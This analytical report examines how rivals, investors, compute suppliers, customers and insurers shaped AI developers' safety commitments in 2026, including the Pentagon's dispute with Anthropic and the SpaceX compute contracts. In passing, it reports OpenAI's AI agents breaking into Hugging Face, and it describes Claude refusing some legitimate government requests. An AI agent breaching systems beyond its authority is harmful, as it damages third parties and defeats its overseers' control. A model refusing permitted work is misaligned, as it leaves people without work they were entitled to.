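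Better visibility might not be enough. Karnofsky doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, and he finds it implausible that the other developers would match a slowdown. The game could represent this with a rival that considers the danger small and gets 4.5 when both race. The required weight is then (5 − 4)/(5 − 4.5) = 2, which is impossible. That rival would race even with full visibility, though a law that bound all developers might restrain it.

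The game also treats restraint as all or nothing, although a developer with a lead can delay somewhat without falling behind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rival as a deadline that lets a developer reach each level of capability at most 12 months late. The developer can take extra compute for safety research from its customers without slowing down, whereas taking it from its other research causes delay. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any model. Those percentages depend on assumed risks and an imagined regulator who enforces the split, so they aren't forecasts.

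If rivals matter mainly because they take the lead, promises that slow a developer down should fail before pledges of compute. Resource dependence theory predicts the opposite order. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge apparently failed within a year, which fits resource dependence theory better, but Anthropic's promise to pause fits the competitive explanation.

### Can competition raise standards?

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look safer. That could work if customers, staff or officials favour the safer company. Anthropic claims some success, because OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

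Rivalry is only one possible reason that companies published safety frameworks. Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to pitch the idea in 2023, and governments asked companies for similar promises at Seoul the next year. Publishing a framework also required little of a company while no model had reached a threshold, and Stelling and colleagues found most of the frameworks weak. Anthropic has better evidence in the companies that adopted filters like its own against biological weapons, because those filters take work to run and sometimes block legitimate customers.

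Companies can copy weaker terms as well. OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic widened its exception, but it may not have taken the idea from Anthropic, since METR had recommended this kind of flexibility in 2023. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now drop their promises to pause without adding the risk reports.

The copying was much faster in September 2026, when Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and Altman matched the promise the same day, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Anthropic acted first and let its rival decide whether to match it, the reverse of what it had done in February. But neither company had to hold back a model to make this promise.

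Competition wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and more than 15 states were investigating. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from METR and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems, would evaluate its models. California's attorney general sued the company over the break-in the same day. OpenAI therefore had good reason to invite evaluators regardless of what Anthropic did.

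Evaluators embedded in both companies could still help with the visibility problem by telling each company whether the other was keeping its promises, without revealing trade secrets. They would need much better access than OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who received limited data and called their own review brief.

### A separate cause or a route for other pressures?

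Under resource dependence theory, rivals have no direct power over a developer because they don't supply anything it needs. But they give its customers, investors and staff an alternative, which, in Emerson's terms, makes those groups less dependent on the developer and gives them more power over it. Much of what looks like competitive pressure therefore comes from customers and investors, and it should ease when they are slow to leave.

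Some competitive pressure doesn't come through customers or investors. A founder who thinks a careless rival would build dangerous AI first has a reason to keep developing AI, even with loyal customers and plenty of cash. A rival's conduct can also make a safeguard less useful. For example, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. Anthropic used the first argument in 2026 and the second in its 2024 exception.

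Anthropic's stated reasons can't show which kind of pressure mattered more, because revenue pays for its safety research. A company that feared losing customers could truthfully say that it feared losing its ability to do that research. The developers that delayed training in 2026 without waiting for every rival to do the same also make it hard to believe that competition always decides. A clearer test would come if Anthropic gained a large lead. The appendix would then require it to delay a highly capable model until it could argue that the risk was contained. If it released the model anyway, investors, customers or the founders' own ambitions would be more likely explanations than pressure from rivals.

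## Whether investors and compute suppliers use their leverage

SpaceX competes with Anthropic and also rents it a large amount of computing power. From early 2027, SpaceX will be able to end that arrangement with 90 days' notice. This gives Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, a way to hurt Anthropic that most of its rivals lack. But he may never use it, and if he does, his reason may have nothing to do with safety. The claim that backers decide which safety commitments last therefore needs evidence that they use their power to influence those commitments, as well as evidence that they could punish a developer.

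### What silence can mean

Leaving aside Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, there is little public evidence of investors or compute suppliers asking a developer to weaken a safety commitment. They may not care about the commitments, or they may think that carrying out a threat would hurt them too much. They may also complain in private, or the developer may have adjusted its commitments before they asked.

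A quiet period does little to separate these explanations. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that backers don't care and that the developer complies before they ask. Suppose also that the chance of a year without visible conflict is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second. (These numbers are invented.) After one quiet year, the probability that backers don't care is:

*0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%*

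Even ten quiet years would raise it only to about 63%. Contracts that tie money to a particular change are much better evidence, as are decisions a developer expects its backers to dislike.

### The SpaceX contracts

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, with lower payments at first. The deal was worth nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and either company could end it on 90 days' notice. Musk described it as a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He wrote that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power became very scarce (NDTV, 2026). So he wanted the short term mainly to protect SpaceX's own supply of chips.

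The two companies kept expanding the deal until October. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) gives the later terms from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, and payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one contract or March 2027 under the other, so the earliest the contracts could end is around late April and late June 2027, respectively.

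SpaceX has a lot to lose if Anthropic leaves. It told investors that an unnamed "Customer B" had provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the next largest customer provided 16.6%. Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report, based on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Customer B was Anthropic. After Bloomberg's report, SpaceX's shares fell 3.2% in premarket trading, according to *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie besorgt* (2026). The company was also planning to invest $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter, though its operations had generated only $13.1 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year.

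Anthropic also has a lot to lose. It will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter at the full rate, well above the $5.6 billion it spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026.

Casciaro and Piskorski measure mutual dependence as the sum of two parties' dependence on each other, and power imbalance as the difference. SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic can be set at 0.345, the share of SpaceX's revenue that comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX could be set at 0.187, SpaceX's share of Anthropic's seven largest compute commitments. Mutual dependence is then 0.53 and the imbalance is 0.16, with SpaceX the more dependent company. However, the SpaceX contracts are much shorter than the others, and at full delivery they would account for about 36% of the yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest deals. Using 0.36 for Anthropic's dependence raises mutual dependence to about 0.7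 and almost eliminates the imbalance.

Neither calculation includes how quickly each company could find a replacement. Musk told investors that SpaceX rents out computing at roughly the spot price, the going rate for immediate use. If so, other customers might pay nearly as much as Anthropic does. However, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* puts the original deal at about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and offering that many at once would probably lower the price. SpaceX could also use the chips for its own models. Anthropic would have three months to find as much computing elsewhere, which seems harder. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic's spread of suppliers gives it more room for error than smaller developers have, but who cautions that contracted capacity may still lack power or permits.

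In November an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. According to it, the contracts wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Neither company was reported to have given notice.

### Musk's right to take the computing back

In May Musk also claimed on X that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" it supplies to Anthropic "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic and remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

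No published filing appears to contain the clause about harm to humanity that Musk described in his post. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in which SpaceX described the contracts to investors, and it mentions only either party's right to leave on 90 days' notice. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus describe the same right and do not mention harm to humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that SpaceX had left the clause out of its press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. The companies could have agreed to it privately, but Musk's post is the only public evidence for it.

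Musk will hardly need the clause in 2027, because he will be able to end the contracts with ordinary notice. Before then, the clause could let him act while the contracts are still locked in, without waiting 90 days.

Musk's stated condition is unusual because it would punish Anthropic for doing harm, whereas proponents of the profit-maximiser argument expect backers to punish caution. But Musk owns a rival developer, and he called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) explains the deal by SpaceX's wish to earn money from unused computers before its stock market listing, and by Musk's feud with Altman. If Musk did cut Anthropic off, it would be hard to tell whether he did it to protect humanity or to help his own company.

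So far Musk has done the reverse, with SpaceX leasing Anthropic more chips. In its prospectus, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can have unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Those incidents are probably far from what Musk meant by harming humanity, but if he had wanted new safeguards, the repeated renegotiations would have been a good time to ask for them.

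### SoftBank's deadline and Microsoft's clause

OpenAI's backers have used their leverage more openly. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to replace its capped-profit structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could withdraw $10 billion of promised funding if OpenAI didn't complete the change by 31 December, according to tportal's *OpenAI i Microsoft u pregovorima, restrukturiranje tek iduće godine?*, which summarises a Financial Times report from that August. SoftBank's position met several of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for obedience. OpenAI knew what SoftBank wanted and badly needed the money, and SoftBank could easily see whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October.

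The cap wasn't strictly a safety commitment, but removing it gave investors a stronger reason to want rapid growth. OpenAI also wanted the change for its own reasons, including the chance to list its shares eventually. SoftBank made delay expensive, but it doesn't seem to have forced OpenAI into a plan the company opposed. Investors didn't get everything, because the nonprofit kept control and the attorneys general obtained new safety powers for it.

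Microsoft bargained over a contract clause more closely related to safety. The clause allowed OpenAI to withhold technology from Microsoft once OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which tportal describes as a system that outperforms people at most work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to delete the clause, but OpenAI wanted to keep at least some version of it. In October 2025 the companies announced that independent experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

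In this report's terms, the clause was reworded, because OpenAI could still declare AGI but doing so would no longer cut Microsoft off from new models. This is probably the best documented case of a compute supplier weakening a restriction that OpenAI had justified by its mission. It is less certain how much the change reduced safety, since the original clause would have kept very powerful AI from one commercial partner, while OpenAI itself could still have built and used it.

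Microsoft made concessions too. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by a partner at the law firm BCLP, notes that OpenAI gained more freedom to use other cloud companies and that Microsoft will lose access to some research technology before the wider partnership ends. Microsoft also ended up with about 27% of OpenAI, below the 30–35% that tportal had reported as likely. This looks like a negotiation between two companies that each had a lot to lose, as we should expect when mutual dependence is high.

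### Amazon and Google as shareholders, suppliers and rivals

Amazon has fewer formal rights over Anthropic than Microsoft has over OpenAI. According to BCLP, Amazon has no comparable licence to Anthropic's technology, and there are no widely reported revenue-sharing terms. Anthropic still depends on its suppliers' hardware, because moving a model tuned for one kind of chip to another takes a lot of engineering and may worsen the model's performance. BCLP calls this "managed dependence".

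Amazon's accounts suggest that it cares more about Anthropic's value than about what Anthropic pays it as a customer. Amazon marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). That is more than four and a half years of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion a year over ten years and from which Amazon must still deduct its costs. A safety promise that reduced Anthropic's chip use in a given month would barely affect Amazon, because the minimum is due anyway, but one that made investors doubt Anthropic's future would cost Amazon far more.

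Google's interests are harder to work out. As a shareholder, it loses if Anthropic holds a model back, but it also sells competing models and might gain customers. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google also rents computing from SpaceX for about $920 million a month. Google therefore competes with Anthropic for scarce capacity while supplying Anthropic with chips, and might welcome a pause that freed some of that capacity.

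*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, is the fullest public account of what such partners can do privately. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and is based on documents the agency ordered the companies to provide. The cloud companies obtained equity and some rights to a share of revenue, along with various consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, and some of the cloud companies received confidential technical and business information.

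The staff worried about competition, particularly that other developers would struggle to get chips and engineers and that developers with partners would find it hard to leave them. They didn't study safety commitments, and the largest contracts of 2026 didn't exist yet. But their findings make partners' public silence even less informative, because a partner with a right to be consulted can object before a decision becomes public. A partner that receives confidential information can also notice a broken promise that customers and journalists would miss.

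### Shareholder votes at the parent companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have their own shareholders, who can propose resolutions at annual meetings. The resolutions are usually advisory, and shareholders mostly use them to request reports. In February 2024, a proposal at Apple for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines got 37.5% of the vote. A year later, Apple's shareholders also rejected a narrower proposal about how the company obtains and uses data for AI. Neither proposal would have made Apple hold back a model, so these votes don't show whether shareholders would accept a delay that cost them money.

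Shareholder vote results at founder-controlled companies need to be adjusted for the founder's votes, which can hide support among other shareholders. If a founder has 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that gets 20%, the proposal won half of the remaining 40%.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's share sale looked like a much bigger test of investors' opinion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that nearly a third of the 335-page filing covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation. Yet Anthropic (2026) sold the shares at $83, above its initial price range.

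The price then moved wildly:

| Date (2026) | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the offering price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | Highest price on the first day | $115.10 |
| 25 November | Lowest price | $73.85 |
| 3 December | Record | $122.18 |

The shares fell 36% from their first-day high to their low, then rose 65% in just over a week, according to figures from Anthropic and CNA. The company's prospects surely didn't change that much in two weeks.

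The warnings evidently didn't stop investors from buying. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, which protects them if something goes wrong. Some investors took these warnings seriously as a commercial problem. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would prevent the AI companies from growing.

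A share price is also a poor measure of the worst risk, which is that AI kills everyone. Anthropic's shares would then be worthless, but so would every other investment. Mowshowitz makes this point by comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, which would perform identically. An investor who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can't avoid it by buying a different share, so that belief needn't reduce what they will pay for Anthropic's shares. The price reflects harm to others only to the extent that it might lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

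Investors also lacked the information they needed to reward safety spending. Anthropic didn't disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). In a separate blog post, it said that safety had received 6% of its computing for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Investors could, however, see from the draft why delaying a release could be expensive. New models drive usage and revenue, and Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

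### Why the rally doesn't show approval of delay

A few days before the record, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next generation of models from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks while the company strengthened its alignment standards and its protection of model weights. Anthropic also moved dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the shares rose 8% to $99 that day.

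It is tempting to conclude that investors liked the delay. To test this, financial economists would estimate an abnormal return:

*abnormal return = actual return − return expected without the news*

The actual return was 8% at the time of the report. The second term depends on how the shares normally move with the market, which nobody can estimate well for a company listed for less than two weeks. An 8% rise to $99 also implies a price of about $92 before the announcement, already well above the low of $73.85. The record on 3 December came in the sixth session of a rally that began before Amodei announced anything.

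Other news was moving the share price at the same time. The earlier fall followed worries about the returns on AI investment, a leadership crisis at Nvidia, and Dario and Daniela Amodei's sales of more than $280 million of shares each, according to CNA. By 1 December two brokers had recommended the stock, and one predicted a further 17% rise.

Even if the announcement raised the price, investors may have liked something other than caution. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, which might have reassured people who feared one. Investors also have their own reasons to want model weights protected. The delay was also small, a loss of some weeks at the start of a long process, and Anthropic could go on selling its existing models. Investors might react differently to a year-long pause, or to the withdrawal of a product already earning money.

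The announcement is better evidence about Anthropic than about its investors. Days after listing, when its managers could reasonably have feared a bad reaction, the company postponed training and said it might extend the delay. This is some evidence against the idea that developers always avoid decisions their backers might dislike. But Anthropic had just raised more than $90 billion, and resource dependence theory predicts that companies are most likely to keep costly promises at such times.

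### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI lost about $39 billion in 2025 and had planned to raise money by listing its shares. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year because of the work needed on safety and alignment, as Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026) reported. Later that month he said the company wouldn't hurry to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

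Altman already had a financial reason to wait. In June, bankers had given OpenAI a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to aim for $1 trillion, according to a New York Times report summarised in Financial Express's *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026). Altman called the lower valuation a "nonstarter". SpaceX's shares had just lost nearly 24% in three trading days, which made advisers nervous about another huge listing. The safety explanation could still be sincere, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after that report. But the company would probably have waited even without safety concerns.

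If Altman did want to keep safety decisions away from the stock market, postponing the listing may not have helped much. OpenAI avoids quarterly scrutiny by staying private, but it still relies on investors who can refuse to fund the next round.

By 1 December that reliance was becoming more visible. CNA cited a report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. Investors may have objected to its safety delays, but they could equally have been worried about its losses, the Hugging Face attack, its asking price or the general mood about AI. Some may have preferred Anthropic's shares because they could sell them at any time.

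In late September OpenAI had also held back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times. This suggests that a shortage of money doesn't always make developers release what they have. But the delay may have been in investors' interests, since another attack by OpenAI's agents could have frightened off the same investors.

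## Whether customers reward or punish safety commitments

A customer that dislikes a safety commitment can take its business elsewhere, and a very powerful one can also scare away other customers. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to do both to Anthropic in 2026. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses. This is the clearest case so far of a customer demanding that a developer drop a commitment.

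### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), its terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a person deciding.

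In autumn 2025 the US defence department planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the same clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's rivals.

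These limits restricted what a customer could do with a finished model. They didn't slow the development of the next one, so keeping them put Anthropic's sales at risk but not its technical position. (Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development in the same month that the dispute came to a head.) The court found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technologically or see what the department asked Claude to do. The department could therefore break the terms without Anthropic's knowledge, even if Anthropic kept its own commitment.

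### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

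Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to defence.

The contract was worth at most about $50 million every six months, or 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's maximum yearly value. Most of the department's leverage therefore came from its influence over other buyers, which would count as withholding through allies in Frooman's scheme.

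The department also needed Claude. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

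### What rivals, customers and investors did

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits largely to existing law and department policy, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit uses that the law might allow. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government cited in court. He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but outsiders also can't check how the department uses OpenAI's models.

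Some consumers took Anthropic's side. TechCrunch, citing the data firm Sensor Tower, reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled from one day to the next after OpenAI announced its agreement. Within days OpenAI added stronger wording on domestic surveillance. The surge was too brief to show that many people will pay for safety, but it shows that some will react to a limit on use when reporters explain it simply.

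Businesses were more nervous. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, Anthropic's lawyer told the court about three of the reactions:

- A financial services company paused negotiations over a $50 million contract.
- A pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months.
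- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and explicitly blamed the dispute.

Another customer replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

None of these customers is known to have objected to the limits themselves. A drug company has no use for autonomous weapons, but it may well fear losing government business. Anthropic also chose the examples to show a judge how much it was being harmed, and had no reason to mention customers who stayed because of its stance.

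Investors shared some of the customers' worries, and Reuters reported in early March that some were pressing Anthropic to calm the dispute. This is the closest thing on the public record to investors asking a developer to give way on safety, though calming the dispute needn't mean dropping the limits. Other investors supported the company. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a group called Values-Led Investors filed an outside brief, as did employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage people in the field from debating the risks openly, even though their employers stood to gain if Anthropic lost government work.

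### Two courts, two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
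| Why the government acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic's speech. In that order, she noted that the limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance, and that nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The department could still choose another supplier, but it couldn't impose the wider ban.

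The Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported, and upheld the designation in September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Claude might not perform when needed, citing tasks Claude had refused and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. Lin's order also discusses an operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned, and records that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

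The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over its models. Lin found it undisputed that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The Washington majority thought it was enough that Anthropic could train restrictions into a future version. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges counted such training as "manipulating" the product, which the law covers even if the supplier has no bad motive. The government may therefore have a stronger reason to exclude a developer that builds a limit into its model, where customers can't ignore it, than one that only writes the limit into a contract.

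Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In her view, Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

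On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks the court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, government contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products and stop using them in defence work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

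The government punished Anthropic for the commitment itself if the Washington court is right, but for defending it in public if Lin is right. On Lin's account, Anthropic might have lost only the contract if it had refused more quietly. Developers who agree with her could decide to keep their limits but say less about them, which would make it harder for others to tell whether the limits were still in place.

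### How costly the refusal was

Anthropic kept the two limits at a cost, though it had first dropped most of its others. Adevărul reported that the company says it has lost billions of dollars of business, but this is its own estimate, and no court has awarded it damages. Its total revenue grew very quickly over the same period. Lin's first order also shielded it from the wider ban within a month, so the most damaging threat never took full effect.

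Anthropic's managers refused the government's demands in February while it was threatening to cut the company off from every defence contractor, and they didn't know then that a judge would protect it. Their refusal suggests that a developer doesn't always give way to a customer that can seriously harm it. It helped that Anthropic didn't depend heavily on any one customer. A developer that relied on government contracts could have held the same beliefs but been financially unable to act on them.

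In November, new investors bought Anthropic shares worth far more than the company lost in the dispute, while the Washington designation was still in force. The day after trading began, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares were already falling when he spoke.

### What businesses pay for

Anthropic argues that safety wins customers. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in December 2025 that no customer asks for a less safe product, and she compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

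The comparison with car safety works for some kinds of AI safety. Buyers learn from a crash test how well a car will protect them, and a bank similarly wants a model that won't leak its clients' data or follow instructions hidden in an email. But a filter that stops a stranger from building a biological weapon mostly protects people who are customers of neither the bank nor Anthropic.

Suppose a safeguard saves the customer *b* a year, saves everyone else *e*, and costs the customer *c* in refused requests, delays and higher prices:

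*The customer wants the safeguard if b > c.*

*It is worth having overall if b + e > c.*

Suppose a safeguard is worth 2 a year to the customer (*b*) and 50 to everyone else (*e*), and costs the customer 5 (*c*). These figures are invented. The safeguard is worth more than ten times what it costs, but the customer still loses 3 a year and would do better to buy from a rival that doesn't have it. Most of the benefit of the commitments in safety frameworks also goes to people other than the customer.

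Anthropic's success with businesses fits its argument that customers reward safety, but doesn't prove it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and estimated that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with 32% of business use of language models to OpenAI's 25%. Those who changed models mostly wanted better performance, and only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year. A company that made the best programming model would have done well in that survey even with an average reputation for safety. The survey is also old by the standards of this market. Better evidence would come from buyers who chose between models of similar quality and price and knew how the suppliers' safety commitments differed.

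### Safeguards that customers disliked

Customers notice a safeguard most when it gets in their way. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to let the agency use the model for its work. The agency apparently didn't think Anthropic had acted maliciously, but government lawyers later used the episode to argue that the company was a supply chain risk.

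Consumers have complained about safeguards too. In September 2025, to protect vulnerable users, OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations to a more cautious model when they turned emotional or sensitive. Paying subscribers objected that they were no longer getting the model they had chosen.

Anthropic could answer the disease agency's complaint by exempting it as a trustworthy customer and keeping the filter for everyone else. Such exceptions are often sensible, because an agency that studies disease may have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. But each exception makes the next one easier to request, and outsiders can't see how many a developer has granted. Anthropic's looser terms for national security work were such an exception, and the department still asked for more.

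Restrictions can make a product more attractive. When Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, US officials began arranging access for their agencies, even though the government was defending its decision to call the company a security risk. Buyers will accept many conditions when they can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

A strong demand for safety should have affected AI companies' sales after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Yet by the end of October, Anthropic's monthly revenue was about two and a half times its average for the first half of the year, so customers evidently weren't leaving the company in large numbers.

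Customers may still have cared about the incidents. Anthropic may have gained customers who no longer trusted OpenAI, and its sales might have grown even faster without any incidents. Many customers also can't leave quickly. Even the Pentagon, which had an unusually strong reason to get rid of Claude, gave itself 180 days to remove it. A company that has built its software around one model may complain for months before switching, and by then the supplier may have fixed the problem or released something better.

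### Insurers

Insurers could in principle reward safety by examining models that businesses can't judge themselves and charging lower premiums to careful developers' customers. So far, many insurers have tried to avoid the risk instead. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that excluded AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Anthropic warned its investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable, according to International Business Times.

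Insurers worry that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 customers have independent losses, each with a standard deviation of σ, the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 × σ, or 100σ. If the same fault hits all of them, that rises to 10,000σ. Selling more policies then mostly makes a bad year worse, instead of making the insurer's results steadier as it normally would.

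A blanket insurance exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. But it leaves customers to pay for their own losses, which might make them care more about reliability. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, takes a more promising approach. It offers insurance for AI agents and links the coverage to independent audits against its own standard. This could reward developers for safeguards that customers can't assess themselves.

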